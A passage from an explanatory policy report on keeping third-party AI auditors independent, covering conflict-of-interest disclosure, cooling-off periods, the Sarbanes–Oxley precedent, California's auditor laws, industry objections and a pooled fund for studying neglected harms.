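The table omits California's ban on fees that depend on the result because it would change none of the figures. But the ban does prohibit the crudest arrangement, in which a client pays extra for a pass.

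Disclosing a conflict of interest helps readers allow for it but doesn't remove it. A supplier that learns the auditor earns half its income from the chatbot company may trust the report less, but can't tell whether the auditor softened anything. Non-financial ties matter too. Curi reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and includes many people worried about AI catastrophe. A disclosure form that covered only fees and shares would miss such links.

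Cooling-off periods are meant to stop auditors from favouring a company they hope to work for. Brundage and colleagues want them in both directions, so that people cannot move straight from working for a developer to auditing it, or from auditing it to working there. An early version of California's auditor bill barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit, according to the Legislature's *AB 1405* analysis. A digest from the news organisation CalMatters describes a weaker rule, which bars them from negotiating or accepting such a job while they are taking part in the audit, so an auditor could still apply once the report was finished.

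A long ban could make evaluators harder to recruit, though. AI companies can pay far more than evaluators can, and a young researcher may refuse an evaluation job that rules out working for those companies for a year. Koivula and Tlaie also point out that people who leave AI companies often own shares they cannot yet sell. Excluding all of them would remove some of the people who know the systems best.

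### What happened after Enron

American financial auditing has used most of these rules at once. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after Enron collapsed, barred audit firms from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. It also made lead audit partners rotate every five years and required a one-year gap before members of an audit team could take certain senior finance jobs at the client. It made independent directors, rather than managers, responsible for hiring the auditor. Finally, it created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect audit firms, funded mainly by fees on listed companies.

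Congress used a levy to pay for the overseer, but companies still pay their own auditors and can keep the same firm when the partner rotates. This is cheaper than a pooled fund for all audits and lets companies choose a firm that knows their business.

Brundage and colleagues report that the Act reduced some conflicts between advice and auditing, but auditors continued to depend on their clients. PCAOB inspectors have repeatedly raised concerns about careless work and about box-ticking that could miss deeper problems. Brundage and colleagues also write that financial auditing had turned into rubber-stamping before the 2008 crisis, which came six years after the Act passed.

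Inspections uncover careless work, so the inspectors' complaints are partly a sign that the overseer was doing its job. They do not show whether audits were better or worse than they would have been without the Act. Congress also introduced the rules together, so it is hard to tell whether the consulting ban, the rotation or the inspections helped most. The history reasonably supports having an overseer, but it is also a reason not to expect independence rules to remove the client's influence.

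Unlike AI auditors, financial auditors also work with detailed standards for company accounts, so an inspector can compare their work with an agreed method. Even so, the public often believes a clean audit rules out fraud, when the auditor has promised only reasonable assurance. AI buyers could make the same mistake about a licensed assessor's approval.

### Too few auditors, and objections from industry

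Every independence rule disqualifies some assessors, and there are few to begin with. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on evaluating frontier AI safety at specialist non-profits and government institutes. Suppose four organisations can test a model for loss of control, but two have advised its developer and a third employs people who own shares in the developer. Rules against those conflicts would leave one organisation, which a rotation rule would eventually disqualify too.

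The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade associations made a similar point, writing that the AI auditing field was "virtually non-existent", without enough standards or resources for complex audits. They wanted auditors to be certified professionals who face consequences for misconduct and have a duty to protect trade secrets. The demand is reasonable, even though companies that would have to undergo audits have an interest in delay, because a developer that can't choose its assessor needs to know that any assessor it gets will keep its model secure.

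Professional rules could help both sides. Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting auditors at several levels, with separate endorsements for specialities, so that a security expert would not automatically qualify to judge bias. They also want auditors to owe duties to AI users and the public as well as to the client, just as financial auditors owe duties to investors. Britain's new consortium is preparing only a voluntary code of ethics, which would give auditors less protection than binding duties when a client asks for a narrower scope.

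Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that California has until January 2029 to set up its compulsory register of auditors. The register will apply only to audits of the controls or systems a company needs to comply with state law. An academic who tests a chatbot for bias from outside the company probably won't need to register, so the rule should not shut out unpaid researchers.

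The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both California laws because they could add a separate set of state rules while national and international standards are still developing. A company selling the same chatbot in ten states could have to pay for ten similar audits. OpenAI supported the laws but also asked Congress for national requirements. SB 813 partly addresses the association's complaint by directing the agency, where practicable, to align its criteria with existing standards and accept audits done for similar rules elsewhere.

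Small firms have the strongest grounds to object to the cost of audits. A £40,000 audit would take 8% of yearly revenue at a start-up earning £500,000, but only 0.04% at a company earning £100 million. The federal draft avoids this problem by exempting developers below its revenue threshold. A levy based on company size would be fairer than a fixed fee, and could pay for audits of small companies whose products carry serious risks.

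Changing the payer also does not make a harm easier to measure, so even a well-paid, fully independent assessor could run a poor test. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know are notoriously hard to build, and that people disagree about which risks matter most.

### Paying for harms that have no buyer

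Most of these proposals would make existing kinds of audit more honest. They would do less to get mental health risks or the working conditions of data labellers checked, because few payers ask about these. Koivula and Tlaie, for example, write mainly about severe risks from general-purpose AI, and the fund they propose could spend all its money on checking for risks from weapons and loss of control.

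California's legislature has tried to require audits of companion chatbots. An early version of a 2025 law would have made operators undergo regular independent audits and publish a summary. The final law only made them tell users that the chatbot is not a person, when users might think it is, and adopt procedures for responding to suicidal users. In July 2026, two more bills requiring yearly audits were before the legislature. They would have the state's attorney general write the professional standards for auditors, and operators would have to hire an auditor whether or not their customers asked for one.

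A pooled fund could instead reserve money for neglected harms. A tenth of the $60 million fund would be $6 million a year. Detecting a rise in chatbot dependence from 5% to 7% takes about 4,400 people, as in the earlier example. At an assumed $200 per person, the fund could pay for six such studies a year. People outside the industry would need to choose the subjects, since a developer has little reason to vote for a study of how many users can't stop using its product. The fund would also need the developer to let researchers contact its users, or would have to recruit them independently, which would cost more.
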